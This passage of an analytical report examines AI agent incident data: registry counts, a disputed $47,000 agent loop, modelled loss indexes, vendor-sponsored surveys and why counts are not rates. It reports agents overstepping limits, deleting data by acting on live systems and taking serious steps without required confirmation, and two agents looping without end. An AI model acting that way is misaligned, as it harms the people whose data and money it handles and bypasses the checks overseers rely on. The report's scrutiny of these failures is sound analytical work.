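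Runaway bills seem to be almost absent from both. A retry loop would best fit ROGUE-AI's category for agents that did damage by trying to recover from an error, which has two incidents. The registry's data on financial losses were too sparse to analyse. The 63 cases in *Token Budgets* fill part of this gap, but Khan selected them because they had overrun, so they can't show how common overruns are.

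### Seven times as many failures without an attacker

ROGUE-AI's eligible incidents more than doubled between 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Because the second period is shorter, the last column compares monthly averages.

| | 2025 | January to October 2026 | Monthly average, 2026 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible incidents | 63 | 136 | 2.6 times |
| Without an attacker | 13 | 77 | 7.1 times |
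| With an attacker | 50 | 59 | 1.4 times |

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in real-world use, and 62 of those (86%) involved no attacker. The most common harm was lost data, in 32 cases. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a copy (23 cases), and taking a serious step without the confirmation or limit that a human procedure would require (21 cases).

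Another 89 incidents were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, and 88 of those involved an attacker. Someone who read only security research would get nearly the opposite impression of what goes wrong.

The 86% figure depends on labels that language models assigned. Another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels and agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. Even if all six disputed incidents were wrongly labelled as having no attacker, 56 of the 72 (78%) would still have had none. A bigger uncertainty is which incidents became public, because a company can easily notice a deleted database but may never notice that an attacker used its agent to copy files.

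### Why these counts are not rates

The catalog can't show whether agents became safer, because calculating a failure rate requires a denominator, such as the number of runs. Monthly failures without an attacker rose 7.1-fold between the two periods. If companies' use of agents also grew 7.1-fold, the failure rate didn't change. If use grew tenfold, the rate fell by 29%, and if use only doubled, the rate more than tripled.

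Journalists also wrote more about agents in 2026, and model companies published more about incidents in their own tests. ROGUE-AI's figures include some of those incidents. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on who publishes most. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted.

Companies have little reason to publicise a loss that no outsider noticed. Amazon's $1.8 million project became public only because the Financial Times saw internal discussions, and Mandiant never named the firm with the $50,000 bill. Small errors, such as a wrong refund that the customer returns or a reminder that annoys one joinery, probably won't appear in any database.

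In the registry, 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. These percentages describe the recorded cases and don't measure how likely an agent is to do harm. Most of the assistant records describe flaws that researchers found and reported before anybody was hurt, whereas most of the records about autonomous systems describe attacks or failures in actual use.

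Reported AI incidents are increasing, but their share of all AI-related events in the news is stable, according to *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference talk on the OECD monitor's data. That suggests much of the increase follows the growth in AI coverage. The share doesn't measure the risk per use, because its denominator is news events. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares themes such as privacy and cyberattacks by their share of coverage, so a theme's share can fall even while its incidents become more frequent.

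### The $47,000 conversation

In one much-repeated story, two agents talked to each other for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* traces it to engineer Teja Kusireddy's post "We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production". ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the same case and names the company as GetOnStack.

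GetOnStack had four agents that helped users research market data. One asked another for help, the second asked the first to clarify, and neither had a rule for ending the exchange. Model costs were $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth, when the team stopped the agents. RapidFlow adds that the team had assumed the rising cost came from user growth.

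The costs for those four weeks add up to $25,658, which leaves $21,342 of the $47,000 unexplained. A late bill or another expense might account for the difference, but neither ZenML nor RapidFlow mentions one or notes the gap.

Two agents could in principle spend that much. At Opus 5.5's current price of $4 per million tokens, $47,000 pays for reading 11.75 billion tokens, or about 12,400 a second for 11 days. If the agents alternated in ten-second turns, each would need to read about 124,000 tokens per turn. That rate would require very long contexts or several conversations looping at the same time. Prices were different in 2025, so the calculation only shows that the story isn't absurd.

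The only evidence is still GetOnStack's own account, and the company was developing a platform to prevent this kind of failure, with 50 teams in a private trial. ZenML warns that the account is also a product pitch. RapidFlow's retelling promotes its own agent business and repeats the weekly figures without new evidence, so it is not a second source. Something like the incident probably happened, but the $47,000 figure is too poorly supported to use in a budget.

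RapidFlow claims that a $50 cap would have ended the loop within minutes. At the fourth week's average of $110 an hour, spending would have reached the cap in 27 minutes. But if the cap had covered the whole system, it would also have stopped the agents during their first week, when they were working normally and cost $127.

### Losses that nobody had

SatGate's *AI Agent Runaway Spend Index* (2026) describes its incidents as "modeled", so its figures are calculations rather than money that any company lost. For April 2026, it gives a median incident cost of $1,840, a maximum of $134,400 and a median saving of 94.2% from spending controls, which SatGate sells.

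For example, the index lists the cost of an uncontrolled retry loop as $7,200 and the cost of the same loop with controls as $250, a saving of 96.5%. Both amounts depend on assumptions about how long the loop runs and where the cap is set. If SatGate assumed that customers took twice as long to notice the loop, the uncontrolled cost would be $14,400 and the saving would rise to 98.3% with no change to the controls.

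The index's headline figures also don't match its own list of incidents. The median cost of the five incidents listed is $9,600, while the headline median of $1,840 is the smallest of the five costs.

Modelled losses help a company decide where to set a cap if it enters its own prices and working hours. They can't show how often loops happen, because the modeller chooses which loops to include.

### Two surveys, 47% and 65%

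Surveys can find losses that companies never publicised. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit organisation, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online. In its report, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 65% of respondents reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the previous 12 months. Consequences included data exposure (61%), disrupted operations (43%) and financial losses (35%). If those percentages refer only to respondents who had an incident, about 95 people, or 23% of the sample, reported a financial loss.

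Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents' access, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. That doesn't make the answers false. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes the 65% as having had a security incident "involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow". An autonomous workflow could be an ordinary script with no language model, and an agent can be involved in an incident that an attacker caused. A company with a runaway bill might not call it a security incident.

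Five days earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance had published a similar survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), sponsored by Zenity, another seller of agent security. Of the 445 respondents, who answered in September and November 2025, 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The gap of 18 percentage points between the surveys is too large to be due to chance if both samples were random. Incidents may have increased in the few months between the two sets of responses, but different wording or respondents could also explain the gap.

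The figure could be too high or too low. People who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer such a survey, which would raise it. But respondents can't report incidents with agents they haven't found, which would lower it. In the January survey, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure the share of companies with an incident, which depends heavily on how much they use agents. If 65% of companies have at least one incident in a year and each company makes 1,000 runs a day, the rate is about one incident in 350,000 runs. If each makes 10 runs a day, the rate is about one in 3,500.

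### What a real rate would need

The model companies have part of the missing information. Anthropic's sample of tool calls shows how many appeared irreversible, but not how many did harm. Anthropic can count a customer's emails but can't easily know that the joinery had already paid. The customer can find that out, so a proper rate of harm would need data from both.

A company also has to record dollars lost as a share of dollars handled, because the same error rate can produce very different losses. Losing one of 1,000 equal refunds costs 0.1% of the money, but paying one of them at 100 times its value, by confusing cents with dollars, costs almost 10%.

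Records of near misses are the hardest to get, because companies seldom report a safeguard that worked. In the registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't describe how the safeguards performed. Suppose the invoice agent drafts 10,000 reminders in a year, 200 of them wrong, and a reviewer stops 180 of those. The firm sees 20 wrong reminders go out, or 0.2%, and may conclude that it no longer needs the reviewer, even though the rate would be 2% without one.

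Collecting more voluntary reports won't produce an incident rate. Kumar and colleagues merge several reports of one event into a single incident, much like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they cite. NASA nonetheless states that its reports can't show how often such events happen.

A company can measure its own failure rate much more easily, because it can log every run, including the uneventful ones, and check a random sample for harm. It needs a large sample to rule out rare failures. If 1,000 randomly chosen runs are all harmless, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.
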